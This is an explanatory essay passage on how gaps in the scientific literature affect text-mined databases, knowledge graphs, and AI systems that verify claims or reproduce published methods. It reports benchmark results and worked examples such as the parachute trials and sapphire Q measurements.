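The software extracted a balanced reaction from only 28% of the solid-state paragraphs. The group read 100 of these paragraphs at random and found that 30 lacked a complete set of starting materials and products. Even an expert could not have reconstructed the reaction from those 30 alone, though other parts of the paper might have helped. If the sample is representative, missing information explains about 30 of the 72 percentage points lost, with a sampling margin of about nine points either way, and software failures explain the rest.

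The group preferred accuracy to a larger number of recipes, so it excluded paragraphs that failed. This kept errors out, but someone who sees only the finished database can't tell whether a reaction is missing because nobody tried it or because a paragraph was incomplete.

The surviving recipes cover chemistry very unevenly. Sun and David counted chemical systems, meaning combinations of elements. The solid-state recipes cover 4,855 systems, and 36% of those account for 80% of the recipes. In the solution data, 7% of the systems account for 80%, and just two account for 20%. The most common systems are all oxides, mainly battery and catalyst materials. Coverage of compounds that combine two metals with one other element varies widely:

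| Other element | Systems known to exist | Systems with an extracted recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 785 | 454 (57.8%) |
| Sulphur | 532 | 72 (13.5%) |
| Nitrogen | 296 | 19 (6.4%) |

Sun and David attribute the shortage of nitrides to the choice of papers. Chemists explored many nitrides before 2000, but the group used only later papers because older ones were scanned images that software could not easily read. They found no clear reason for the shortage of sulphides. Neither gap necessarily comes from authors leaving out the obvious, but a model trained on the data would be unreliable for both groups of compounds.

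Even where there are many recipes, they are much alike. The database has 237 entries for the chemical system that includes YBCO, a well-known superconductor. About 80% of them get their barium from barium carbonate, so a count of sources would favour the carbonate by a wide margin. It requires many hours of heating, with pauses to regrind the powder. In 2001 a one-page article in a teaching journal, which was not in the database, reported that barium peroxide shortened a student laboratory exercise from 12 hours to 4. Sun and colleagues later made YBCO from the peroxide in 25 minutes. Barium peroxide is hard to weigh accurately because it slowly turns into carbonate in air, but Sun and David conclude that chemists mostly follow earlier published recipes instead of looking for better ones.

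Many recipes also lack details. In the solid-state data, 1,090 recipes have no useful information about the operations, and about a quarter of the chemical formulas with variable proportions leave those proportions unspecified. The recipes have an F1 score of 93% when only the chemical compositions count, but 51% when temperatures, times and other attributes count as well. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are right with the share of the right items that the software found.

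Other details never reached the papers. Chemists told Sun and David in conversation that oxynitrides can be easier to make in winter than in summer, that using a metal container instead of a plastic one can change the crystal form of calcium carbonate, and that grinding a powder differently can affect how well a battery material works. These are anecdotes, but they resemble the case of the TEA laser, whose electrical lead mattered although nobody had written that down. Sun and David call such factors "unknown unknowns". They want authors to describe sensible attempts that failed, and to report conditions such as humidity and crucible material when they know these matter.

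Models trained on the recipes reproduced what chemists do. One predicted the heating temperature to within 100°C half the time. Its most useful input was the average melting point of the ingredients, which matches Tammann's rule, an old guideline to heat powders to at least a third to a half of their melting points. Sun and David argue that the model may have learned only that chemists follow the rule, not that the rule gives the best temperature. Predictions of heating times may likewise reflect the convenience of leaving an oven on overnight. Another model, allowed to suggest up to five sets of ingredients, included the published set 82% of the time, but that doesn't show the published set was the best choice.

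Experiments on another kind of synthesis support this reading. Jia and colleagues, whose work Sun and David cite, found that an ingredient's popularity did not correlate with whether the reaction succeeded. Models trained on randomly chosen reactions also did better than models trained on a larger set of reactions chosen by people.

### What the unusual recipes revealed

The database proved more useful for finding exceptions. Chemists told Sun that a publishable recipe often takes 10 to 30 attempts, and that they start with common ingredients and a round temperature. A published recipe of 12 hours at 900°C therefore suggests that an early attempt worked. One that calls for 3.75 hours at 835°C, or for unusual ingredients, suggests many attempts that the authors may not have described. When Sun sorted the recipes into simple and complex ones, he noticed that some chemists had used an ingredient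 that already contained two metals instead of the usual simple oxides.

One such recipe was for Sr₂FeMoO₆, an oxide of strontium, iron and molybdenum. Dinia and colleagues explained in their paper that heating all the usual ingredients together left an impurity, SrMoO₄. They got a pure product by combining strontium and iron first, then adding the molybdenum. Calculated energies suggest that the order matters because forming the impurity uses up 93% of the energy that drives the whole reaction, leaving little to turn the impurity into the product. Combining strontium and iron first uses only 25%.

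This led Sun and his colleagues to hypothesise that, because three powders can meet only at a single point, they probably react two at a time where grains touch, and that chemists should therefore choose ingredients that save most of the energy for the final step. The database contained 20 more recipes that fitted the pattern. Experiments also supported the idea. The researchers used X-rays and electron microscopy to watch YBCO form through a sequence of reactions between pairs of ingredients. A robotic laboratory then made 35 known oxides from both standard ingredients and ones chosen to save energy for the final step, and the latter often did better. The hypothesis does not reliably predict the first reaction in sulphides or in compounds of metals with each other.

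Training a model on the whole database would probably not have led to this idea. The unusual recipes were too rare to influence the averages, and some of the best ingredients in the robotic experiment do not appear in the database. The database also lacked Dinia and colleagues' explanation, because the software did not extract discussions of why a recipe worked. Sun could read the explanation because each recipe linked to its paper.

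### Gene pairs and hubs

In biomedicine, experiments can test whether the links described in papers are real. Newsham, Kovačević and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Inference of Causal Structures in Biology*, studied the 100 cancer genes that PubMed abstracts mention most often, among those with suitable experimental data. In the experiments, researchers had turned down one gene at a time in a line of human leukaemia cells and measured the activity of the others. If turning down gene A significantly changed the activity of gene B, Newsham and colleagues counted A as a cause of B. They then checked whether PubTator, a tool that finds relations between genes in papers, had any published evidence about each pair.

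| | Causal link in the experiment | No causal link | Share causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evidence | 123 | 5,639 | 2.1% |
| No published evidence | 78 | 4,060 | 1.9% |

The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.21), but with only 201 causal pairs, the test could have missed a modest association. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two shares is about 0.85 to 1.5. The published evidence also included any kind of association in any tissue, while the experiment measured one effect in one type of cell. A paper about two genes in the liver can be right even if neither affects the other in leukaemia cells. So the result is weak evidence that papers are wrong, but it is a good reason not to assume that a link in a database is causal in a particular type of cell.

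Newsham and colleagues made this comparison without a language model. In separate tests, they asked Gemma2-9B-it, a small Google model from 2024, to estimate the chance that one gene affects another. They measured how often it ranked a causal pair above a non-causal one, where guessing would score 0.5. Its best score was 0.625, when it was given no literature. Adding passages that PubTator had found lowered the score to 0.567 under the same conditions. They thought larger models might do better, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

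One of Gemma's answers contained a closed-world error. When the prompt gave general descriptions of the genes ATR and CD47, the answer included "a lack of known direct interactions" as a reason to think an effect unlikely. The experiment found that ATR affects CD47. When the prompt included two published passages linking the genes, the model gave a probability of at least 0.75.

Uneven attention also affects programs that predict missing links in a knowledge graph, for example to suggest a new use for an old drug. Many of these programs turn each thing and each relation into a list of numbers. In a simple version, TransE, the score of a triple is

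f(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

where h is the first item, r the relation and t the second item. The closer h + r comes to t, the more plausible the triple. During training, the program also generates triples that are not in the graph and learns to give them low scores. This treats them as false, although some may be true facts that nobody has recorded.

Most items in a graph have few links, but some, called hubs, have thousands. In GNBR, a graph extracted from PubMed abstracts, the median item has 3 links and the largest hub has about 8,200. Sosa, Neculae and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating the semantics-topology trade-off for knowledge inference-based pharmacological discovery*, tested whether prediction programs use the meaning of links or mainly their number. They randomly changed the labels on links, so that "inhibits" might become "causes", but didn't change the labels they wanted to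 predict. They measured how much worse the programs became at recovering hidden links between drugs and the diseases they treat, then repeated the test after removing three-quarters of the links, mostly those attached to hubs.

| Graph | Program | Loss from scrambled labels, full graph | Loss after thinning the hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNBR (from abstracts) | TransE | 16% | 30% |
| GNBR (from abstracts) | RotatE | 2% | 22% |
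| Hetionet (from structured databases) | TransE | 34% | 75% |
| Hetionet (from structured databases) | RotatE | 23% | 60% |

With the hubs in place, RotatE, a more flexible program, predicted treatments from GNBR almost as well with meaningless labels as with real ones. Thinning the hubs made the labels matter much more. Removing the same number of links at random had a much smaller effect, with RotatE's loss from meaningless labels rising only from 2% to 7% on GNBR and from 23% to 28% on Hetionet. This suggests that the labels mattered more mainly because the hubs were thinned, not because the graph was smaller.

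*Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2021) similarly reports that programs seemed to rank highly connected items near the top regardless of context. Sosa and colleagues also cite a baseline that predicts links well using only the number of links each item has.

Some genes do take part in many diseases, so a preference for hubs, the genes with many recorded links, can be reasonable. But the number of links also depends on which subjects received funding and attention. A program that relies on link counts will do well on tests made from existing links, but it will tend to recommend what researchers have already studied most. It will be least useful for neglected diseases, where a new suggestion might help most.

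### Auditing what is missing

Newer systems store more of the context that SemRep loses. *Large Knowledge Model* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of about 1.4 billion claims from papers across the major sciences. A language model extracts each paper's questions, conclusions and premises, the reasoning that connects them, and the conditions under which the claims hold, and it identifies weak points in the argument. Each claim links to its source.

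Huang and colleagues audited 3,904 extracted items from 100 randomly chosen papers. A language model compared each item with the full paper, and experts reviewed every item it flagged. They confirmed that about 38 items (0.97%) contained something the paper did not support. Typical errors were a correct number attached to the wrong thing, or an effect with its direction reversed. The true rate could be higher, because the experts did not review items the model had passed. If the same rate holds for all 1.4 billion claims, about 14 million contain unsupported content.

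Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the audit did not measure omissions and that the system may not fully capture evidence that appears mainly in figures, tables or equations.

Invented content is easier to check for than omissions because an auditor can look for each extracted item in the paper. To find omissions, someone must first list everything the paper contains, and experts may disagree about what counts as a separate claim. Huang and colleagues faced a related problem when they tested how well the system finds evidence for and against 279 scientific claims. It found 818 of 1,125 known matches between a claim and a paper, compared with 443 for an earlier search system. But the 1,125 matches came from earlier human annotations and the two systems' results, so a relevant paper that all of these had missed would not count as an omission.

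Sun's group could count omissions because a recipe has required parts, such as a starting material, and 100 paragraphs were enough for a rough estimate. A similar check could work for clinical trial reports, which need to state a dose and a number of patients. It would not work for general background knowledge, which no list could cover. An expert could compare a database with its papers line by line, find every sentence captured correctly, and still not notice that the link between microalbuminuria and kidney damage was missing.

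## What happens when an AI system checks a claim that no paper states?

A gap in a database can go unnoticed until someone asks about the missing fact. An AI system that checks the fact against the literature will then find no paper that states it, but must still give a verdict.

Researchers call this kind of checking scientific claim verification. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task and a dataset for it, SciFact. A system has to find the abstracts in a collection that support or refute a given claim and label each one SUPPORTS or REFUTES. Every other abstract gets the label NOINFO, which later datasets call "not enough information".

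Each label applies to one claim and one abstract. "People have spleens" paired with an abstract about lasers gets NOINFO, which is correct even though the claim is true. Wadden and colleagues did not ask for an overall verdict on each claim, because that would take a team of experts and a systematic review. But most users want to know whether the claim is true. A system that has found only NOINFO abstracts can abstain, reporting that the evidence does not settle the question, or it can treat the lack of support as a reason to reject the claim.

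### Which claims the datasets contain

To write SciFact's 1,409 claims, annotators took sentences in which one paper cites another and reworded them as single checkable statements. An expert then negated some of them to create claims that the cited papers contradict. Because every claim comes from a citation, SciFact leaves out facts that a field has stopped citing or never mentions. Even in the cited abstracts, the annotators found evidence for or against the claim only 63% of the time.

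Some verdicts depend on a fact that the abstract leaves out. One SciFact claim is that rapamycin slows ageing in fruit flies. The abstract reports that feeding the drug to adult *Drosophila* lengthens their lives, so a reader must know that *Drosophila* is a fruit fly to choose the label SUPPORTS. The 2020 baseline system got this wrong, though a current language model would be unlikely to.

In another example, the same system labelled an abstract as support for the claim that coronavirus patients had responded well to lopinavir/ritonavir, an antiviral treatment. The abstract reported only that the amount of virus fell, so this label depends on a more doubtful assumption, that less virus means a better clinical response. The system also found another abstract reporting that the treatment had failed to cure patients. Someone who saw only the first label could not tell that it depended on an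 unwritten assumption.

In *SciFact-Open*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) checked 279 of the SciFact claims against 500,000 abstracts instead of about 5,000. They found 460 cases in which an abstract supported or refuted a claim. Half of these cases involved just 34 claims (12%), while 125 claims had only one relevant abstract each. The well-studied claims tended to be short and to mention common things. For example, "Obesity is determined in part by genetic factors" gained 19 relevant abstracts from the larger collection, but a claim about the survival of mice with a particular tumour mutation gained none.

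Researchers publish on the genetics of obesity because they still want to know which genes matter and how much. A claim can be broad and familiar without prompting such research.

In SciFact-Open, "not enough information" often means that no annotator checked the abstract against the claim. Pairing 279 claims with 500,000 abstracts gives about 140 million pairs. Annotators read the 732 new pairs that four existing systems had rated most likely to contain evidence, and found evidence in 251. The researchers treated the unread pairs as containing none. Wadden and colleagues calculated that the same procedure would have found 82% of the evidence they already had from SciFact, so it probably missed some in the larger collection too.

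### How systems did on 718 expert claims

Ai, Wu and colleagues tested overall verdicts in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026). They built a dataset, ProClaim-eval, from five expert-maintained databases and used the curators' records to decide which claims the experts accept.

| Database | Subject | Accepted claims | Rejected claims | Where the rejected claims come from |
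|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectomeDB | Signals between cells | 184 | 121 | Entries that curators later threw out |
| SIGNOR | Proteins that switch each other on or off | 38 | 63 | Removed entries, and true ones with "activates" and "inhibits" swapped |
| ExTRI | Proteins that control genes | 49 | 76 | Effects that papers report as absent |
| NASA Exoplanet Archive | Planets around other stars | 55 | 47 | Supposed planets that turned out not to be |
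| NUBASE | Long-lived excited states of atomic nuclei | 77 | 8 | Reported states that later work disproved |

A system could answer SUPPORT, REFUTE or UNCERTAIN (an abstention). The researchers measured agreement, the share of all claims on which the system's answer matched the experts' position. Since the experts' position was always to accept or reject the claim, an abstention counted as a disagreement.

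They first tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, on the 406 claims from SIGNOR and ConnectomeDB. Given one expert-chosen abstract per claim, the model agreed with the experts on 60.3%. Given five abstracts from an ordinary search, it agreed on 52.2%, and with no papers it agreed on about 55%. Experts accept 222 of these claims, so answering SUPPORT every time would have scored 54.7%.

Ai and colleagues found that both set-ups produced too many REFUTE answers. The model often found no explicit support for a claim in the few abstracts it had, some of them irrelevant, and treated this as refutation.

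The instructions encouraged this by defining REFUTE to cover both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that a thorough search fails to substantiate. The rationale is that a scientific claim carries the burden of proof, so REFUTE means that the evidence does not justify accepting the claim, not that the claim is false. A curator deciding whether to keep a database entry could sensibly use this definition. But reading five abstracts is hardly a thorough search, and most people who read "refuted" will take it to mean "false". The experiment also can't show how often a model would make this mistake without such an instruction.

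*LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks statements written by a language model, gives its checker the opposite instruction. If the evidence does not mention something, the verdict must be "insufficient", not "refuted". It reports that without this rule a naive checker confuses the two and counts too many statements as false, so the tendency does not come only from Ai and colleagues' wording.

The table below gives each system's agreement with the experts, with its abstention rate in brackets. PaperQA2 is a research assistant that keeps a ranked store of evidence summaries. Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI) are general-purpose agents. In this test, they could search for papers but could not search the web. ProClaim is the researchers' own system.

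| System | SIGNOR | ConnectomeDB | ExTRI | NUBASE | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, no search | 63% (26%) | 53% (25%) | 21% (66%) | 5% (95%) | 7% (89%) |
| Sonnet 4.6, five abstracts | 66% (10%) | 48% (12%) | 60% (6%) | 13% (32%) | 36% (55%) |
| OpenScholar | 36% (58%) | 50% (32%) | 22% (73%) | 2% (98%) | 3% (96%) |
| PaperQA2 | 71% (11%) | 70% (8%) | 79% (13%) | 19% (33%) | 69% (17%) |
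| Claude Code | 83% (4%) | 74% (5%) | 82% (10%) | 22% (65%) | 55% (33%) |
| Codex | 86% (4%) | 74% (3%) | 79% (10%) | 19% (59%) | 57% (28%) |
| ProClaim | 80% (12%) | 78% (5%) | 72% (14%) | 52% (36%) | 66% (14%) |

The nuclear claims from NUBASE show most clearly how a poor search can lead a model to reject true claims. Physicists discovered all 77 of the accepted states in 2015 or later. Searching for the full sentence of each claim returned no papers for 83 of the 85 claims, so the researchers searched for the name of the nucleus and "isomer half-life" instead. Without any papers, Sonnet abstained on 95% of the claims and made almost no errors. With the five abstracts, it abstained on 32%, was right on 13% and was wrong on 55%, or about 47 claims. Since 8 of the 85 claims are false, Sonnet rejected at least 39 states that exist, if it gave a verdict on all 47.

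Part of this change comes from the instructions. Without papers, the model could answer UNCERTAIN if it did not know enough. With papers, it was to answer UNCERTAIN only if it found relevant evidence that did not settle the matter, and REFUTE if a thorough search found nothing.

The question-answering system OpenScholar was far more cautious. On SIGNOR it abstained on 58% of claims and was right on about 86% of those it answered. But its agreement score was only 36%, close to the 32% that random answers would get. Abstaining would be a reasonable response to a claim that no paper states, but the agreement score would count it as a failure.

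### What raised agreement

In each round, ProClaim searches for papers, extracts the facts that bear on the claim, and labels each fact as supporting, refuting or neutral. It saves these facts, with links to their papers, in a file outside the model's working text. A separate judge then rates the sufficiency of the evidence from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.8, the system looks for what is missing and searches again, for up to four rounds.

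ProClaim agreed with the experts on 73% of all 718 claims, compared with 68% each for Claude Code and Codex (p = 0.022). Ai and colleagues ran further tests on 40 claims from each database to find out which parts of ProClaim helped.

Sonnet agreed with the experts on 77% of claims when it read the extracted facts, 70% when it read the full text of the same papers where available, and 65% when it read only their abstracts. An agent that had the same search tools and kept everything in its working text agreed with them on 60%, or 63% if it also received extracted facts.

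When a small neural network trained on SciFact-Open judged when to stop, the system agreed on 77% of claims, compared with 65% when it had to use all four rounds. On three of the databases, the small network did about as well as Sonnet in the same role (83% and 80%, p = 0.50).

The improvement required processing far more text. On SIGNOR, ProClaim's main agent processed about 627,000 input tokens (word fragments) per claim, compared with about 2,100 for reading five abstracts. Ai and colleagues warn that they used one main model, with extended reasoning turned off, and that with 40 claims per database, small differences are only indicative.

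Better searching helps with the claims in ProClaim-eval because researchers have published on nearly all of them, including the false ones. An empty search there usually means that the search failed. For a claim that nobody has written down, a fourth round of searching finds no more than the first. If ProClaim followed its instructions literally, it would then answer REFUTE.

The experiment shows how a fruitless search can lead to a rejection, but because these are all specialist claims, it does not measure how often this happens to common-sense claims. In every database except ConnectomeDB, the researchers deliberately removed well-known facts by dropping accepted claims that a small language model got right five times out of five without searching. A claim such as "people have spleens" would have been removed.

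Fact-checking datasets on more everyday subjects have the same limitation. AVeriTeC, for example, collects claims that fact-checkers have investigated, so someone must have thought each one worth checking. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in AVeriTeC's second competition scored above 0.1 on claims with too little evidence or with conflicting evidence.

None of these datasets directly tests systems on everyday claims that nobody disputes. Such a test would need both obvious truths and falsehoods that papers are equally unlikely to state, such as "people have three spleens". Without the falsehoods, a system could get a perfect score by accepting every claim.

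### When silence counts as evidence

How much an empty search should change someone's mind depends on how likely the search was to find something. Suppose a claim has probability *p* of being true before the search. Let *a* be the chance that the search finds a paper stating it if it is true, and *b* the chance that it finds one if the claim is false. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the claim is true becomes

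p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

The table applies this to two kinds of claim, using invented numbers. Each kind has 1,000 claims, 900 of which are true.

| | Too obvious to publish | Often studied |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a true claim in a paper | 5% | 90% |
| Chance of finding a false claim in a paper | 1% | 10% |
| True claims for which the search finds nothing | 855 | 90 |
| False claims for which the search finds nothing | 99 | 90 |
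| Chance that a claim is true if the search finds nothing | 89.6% | 50% |

Failing to find a claim in the literature is evidence against it only if a paper could be expected to state it. For the obvious claims, finding nothing barely changes the probability, because papers rarely state such claims even when they are true. A system that rejected every obvious claim it couldn't find would reject 954 of them, 855 of them wrongly. For the often-studied claims, finding nothing cuts the probability from 90% to 50%, because a true claim would probably have turned up.

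The quality of the search matters too. If a poor search finds only half of the true claims in the second column, a claim there is still 83% likely to be true after an empty result. Similarly, papers on the nuclear claims existed, but the search rarely found the right ones.

The starting probability also matters. In ProClaim-eval, 56% of the claims are true. If a search as good as the one in the second column found nothing, a claim would be only about 12% likely to be true, so rejecting it would be reasonable. The rule that Ai and colleagues used therefore suits specialist claims and a good search, while the rule in LLMpedia suits facts that authors leave out. A system that applies either rule to everything will make avoidable mistakes. To choose the right rule, the system has to estimate how likely anyone was to write the claim down, which is hard because few studies have measured this.

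### Can models tell when a search is incomplete?

If a source is certain to list every true case, *a* is 100% and an empty search rules the claim out. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models recognise this. In one example, someone asks whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The answer is no if the official index of all titles has no match, but unknown if the top 20 results of a keyword search have no match, even when both lists show the same titles.

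The main test contains 2,500 pairs of examples. The two examples in a pair have the same question and the same listed facts, and differ only in the completeness or scope of the source. Three fairly small models took the test without special instructions. When the evidence did not cover the question, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" in 37% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41%, and Gemma-4-12B in 76%.

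Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered these rates to 28%, 12% and 25%. Telling the models to prefer "unknown" when in doubt often reduced one kind of error but increased another. Compared with the explained rule alone, it cut Qwen's wrong "no" answers from 27% to 13% but raised its needless "unknown" answers from 13% to 31%.

The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that a list was incomplete. In the main conditions, none of them recognised more than 28% of these lists as partial. With real conference proceedings and no special instructions, Haiku gave the right answer for only 20% of the partial lists of titles. The results of a paper search are also a partial list, and are seldom labelled as incomplete. Stronger models, which were not tested, may do better.

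Models can also make the opposite mistake and accept related text as support. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained small verification models on versions of SciFact that differed only in their examples of "not enough information". In one version, these examples had a blank marker in place of evidence. The model trained on that version spotted blanks perfectly, but it recognised none of 54 examples in which the text was on the right subject but did not settle the claim. It mostly answered SUPPORT instead. A model trained on harder examples recognised 69% of them.

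A search for an unwritten fact would often return papers that assume the fact without stating it. Searching for "People have spleens" would bring up papers on enlarged spleens, spleen surgery and blood disorders. A system that treated one of these as support would reach the right verdict, but the reader might not find a sentence in the paper that states the fact. If the system relied on its model's memory instead, it would need to label the fact as uncited.

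### Medicine's parachute problem

Doctors have argued about a similar problem for more than 20 years, starting with a joke paper. Smith and Pell (2003), in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, searched medical databases for randomised trials of parachutes, in which chance would decide who got one, and found none. They suggested that everyone might benefit if the most radical supporters of evidence-based medicine took part in such a trial.

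In 2003, a system that accepted only randomised trials would have found no support for the claim that parachutes save lives. Other evidence for it is overwhelming. About 1.1 in 100,000 parachute jumps are fatal, while people who fall from an aircraft without a parachute almost always die. Nobody had run a trial because nobody doubted the result and no ethics committee would have allowed it.

Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues (2018) ran a trial of parachutes, reported in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft*. They screened 92 aircraft passengers, of whom 23 agreed to jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack. The participants jumped from stationary aircraft at an average height of 0.6 metres, while the people who did not take part were at an average height of 9,146 metres. No one in either group of jumpers died or suffered a major injury, according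 to a summary in ENTtoday, a magazine for ear, nose and throat doctors.

The parachute trial filled a gap in the literature with a misleading result. If a program like SemRep extracted the main finding without its conditions, the database would contain the claim that parachutes do not prevent death. A system that ranked evidence by study design would then put this trial above everything else known about parachutes. To interpret the trial correctly, a reader needs to know the height of the jump and the common-sense fact that a drop of 0.6 metres rarely kills anyone. A current language model would probably recognise the trial because it is a famous joke. The same problem would be harder to spot in a serious trial that tested a treatment on patients who hardly needed it.

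Some authors have used the parachute paper to argue that a treatment they favour needs no trial. Hayes, Kaestner and colleagues (2018), in *Most medical practices are not parachutes*, went through 822 articles that cited it and found 35 that compared a particular medical practice to a parachute. For 22 of these practices, they found at least one randomised trial, finished or not.

| Outcome of the trials | Practices |
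|---|---|
| Clear benefit | 6 |
| Mixed results | 5 |
| No benefit or net harm | 5 |
| Stopped early | 2 |
| Still running or not yet published | 4 |

Even where the trials showed a clear benefit, it was much smaller than a parachute's. In the five cases where Hayes and colleagues could calculate the benefit, the treatment prevented the bad outcome in 11 to 31 of every 100 patients, while a parachute saves nearly everyone. Counting the mixed results as successes, half of the 22 practices worked. That is about the usual success rate for treatments that doctors are unsure about, so the practices compared to parachutes were no more likely to work than those treatments.

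These 35 practices are not a fair sample of everything doctors consider obvious. Authors rarely defend a practice that nobody questions, so the comparison tends to appear where there is already some doubt. The 13 practices without a trial include some that few doctors would want to test against doing nothing, such as mechanical ventilation for injured lungs and surgery for acute bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer lining.

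This selection suggests a warning sign for a system that makes allowances for obvious facts. When an author argues that a claim is too obvious to need evidence, the claim is probably one that researchers often study, so missing evidence counts against it. In 2011 and 2014, for instance, two articles argued that stents, small tubes that hold an artery open, help some patients with narrowed kidney arteries so much that the stents can be likened to parachutes. Hayes and colleagues counted the trial evidence as refuting the claim.

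## What happens when an AI system follows a method as published?

An AI system that checks a claim can abstain if the literature leaves something out, but one that carries out a published method has to choose any missing temperature, threshold or correction before it can continue. Authors write methods sections for colleagues, who make most of these choices from training and habit. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* that a single omission can leave an AI agent with several procedures that all run but give different numbers.

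### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated for no deep reason, such as when someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what others need to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do without our being able to describe how. Chicago Reference, a publisher's page for Collins's 2010 book, gives the example of balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by living in that group. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work but can't judge how far a finished loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Collins thinks people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but sees no way at present to do so for collective knowledge.

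*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) gives earlier examples of these kinds of tacit knowledge in a laboratory. It follows physicists who were measuring how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing. The longer it rings, the higher its quality factor, or Q. For about 20 years a group in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million, while nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million. A Glasgow group passed 100 million in June 1999, after exchanging visits with Moscow.

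The experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it vibrating and measure how fast the vibration fades. Any energy that escapes into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the crystal look worse than it is. A visitor from Moscow, whom Collins calls Checkhov, showed the Glasgow group how to reduce these losses.

Some of the knowledge Checkhov passed on was relational. The Glasgow group pumped air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each run. In trial runs, Checkhov pumped for half as long and accepted a poorer vacuum, which left time for more of them. Checkhov also used a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal. Either fact would fit in a sentence, but few authors would think to report the vacuum in a trial run. A diagram in the Moscow group's book did show a short thread, but readers could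 easily have taken it for a rough sketch.

Greasing the thread was closer to a somatic skill. The Moscow group's book said that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but it didn't say how much to use. One Glasgow physicist judged the amount by looking at the band of grease on the crystal and going by "a feel for what's enough". Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it behind an ear, and the Glasgow group found that only some people had the right kind of skin for this. Their notebooks have entries such as "Fred-greased Russian thread". The fit is loose, because in 2001 Collins was using an older list of five kinds of tacit knowledge and put the grease under several of them.

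The groups did not have to pass on collective knowledge, because both already shared a broad "language of science". A newcomer without that background would presumably have needed this knowledge too, for instance to know what counts as a fair measurement.

Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's 2010 book, classifies craft knowledge as collective if it spreads between laboratories only when people move between them. But Collins classifies much of the knowledge that builders of the TEA laser lacked as relational. If Collins is right, authors could write down more of this knowledge than they do.

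Failures are also hard to interpret. After Checkhov's first visit, the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 different suspensions on a crystal he left behind, and never got above about 20 million. Checkhov then checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. The Glasgow group had kept going because they had worked beside Checkhov and trusted him. An AI system that gets the wrong number from a published method has to work out whether the fault lies in its own work, the paper or the material, usually with nobody to ask.

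### Twelve routes to one number

Wang and colleagues had AI agents repeat published astronomy studies using the papers and public data. One agent turned each paper into notes, another planned the work, a third wrote and ran the analysis, and a fourth checked the results. A fifth settled disagreements between them, with the help of a second model.

They began with a 2022 paper by Rix and colleagues about old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. Every run confirmed the main finding, that stars with few heavy elements cluster towards the centre. But the selection rule in the paper gave nearly 30,000 stars, while Rix and colleagues had used between 18,000 and 20,000. The agents also failed to reproduce the size of the cluster, which Rix and colleagues put at about 2.7 kiloparsecs, or 8,800 light years.

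Wang and colleagues identified three choices that the paper did not settle. An analyst could define the sample of stars in three reasonable ways, include or exclude the sky close to the plane of the galaxy, and apply or ignore a correction to the measured parallaxes. Parallax is the tiny yearly shift in a star's apparent position that astronomers use to calculate its distance. These options gave 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible analyses, and the researchers settled on this set before running any of them.

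All twelve ran without errors, and their results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. One of them, which applied the correction and used the whole sky, gave about 2.70 kiloparsecs.

The correction was 0.02 milliarcseconds. In the simplest calculation, a star's distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by its parallax in milliarcseconds. A star with a parallax of 0.125 would be 8 kiloparsecs away, and adding 0.02 to the parallax reduces that distance to 6.9 kiloparsecs. For a star only 1 kiloparsec away, the same correction changes the distance by 2%. The correction therefore matters most for distant stars, such as those near the centre of the galaxy.

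Rix and colleagues had reported this correction in their paper, and the agents had read it. But it came earlier in the text and was not repeated as a step in calculating the cluster's size. The agents did not connect the correction to that calculation until the twelve results showed how much difference it made. An experienced astronomer might have made the connection at once. The agents already had the number, so a better search would not have helped. Rix and colleagues did not explain why a single constant correction suited these particular stars, or when someone using other data would need a new one.

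The match with 2.70 is weak evidence that the agents found the original route. Twelve results spread evenly between 2.16 and 3.53 would be about 0.12 apart, so one of them would fall within about 0.06 of any published value in that range. Wang and colleagues did not use the published value to choose or adjust the routes, but they too conclude that matching a number does not validate the reasoning behind it.

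They then examined thirteen astronomy papers from *Nature*. Two models processed each paper, and a human expert reviewed the problems the models found. Eleven papers left at least one choice unspecified in the steps from the public data to the published number. One paper, for example, gave the number of simulations as 330, 1,000 and 200 in different places. Others lacked software versions or the settings for a statistical fit.

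Eleven of the thirteen papers failed, but the test was strict. A paper failed if it left even one choice open, including one that would hardly affect the result. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of such choices only for the paper by Rix and colleagues. Some of the problems they list come from software that garbled the text, for example by turning an exponent into part of a number, or from disagreements between the two models. They marked unresolved cases as unverified, but classifying the rest still required judgement.

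Wang and colleagues' own preprint also doesn't name the models, and it has placeholders for the versions, settings, number of runs, dates and code link. Without these details, nobody can tell whether the agents missed the correction because the models were weak or whether the best current models would miss it too.

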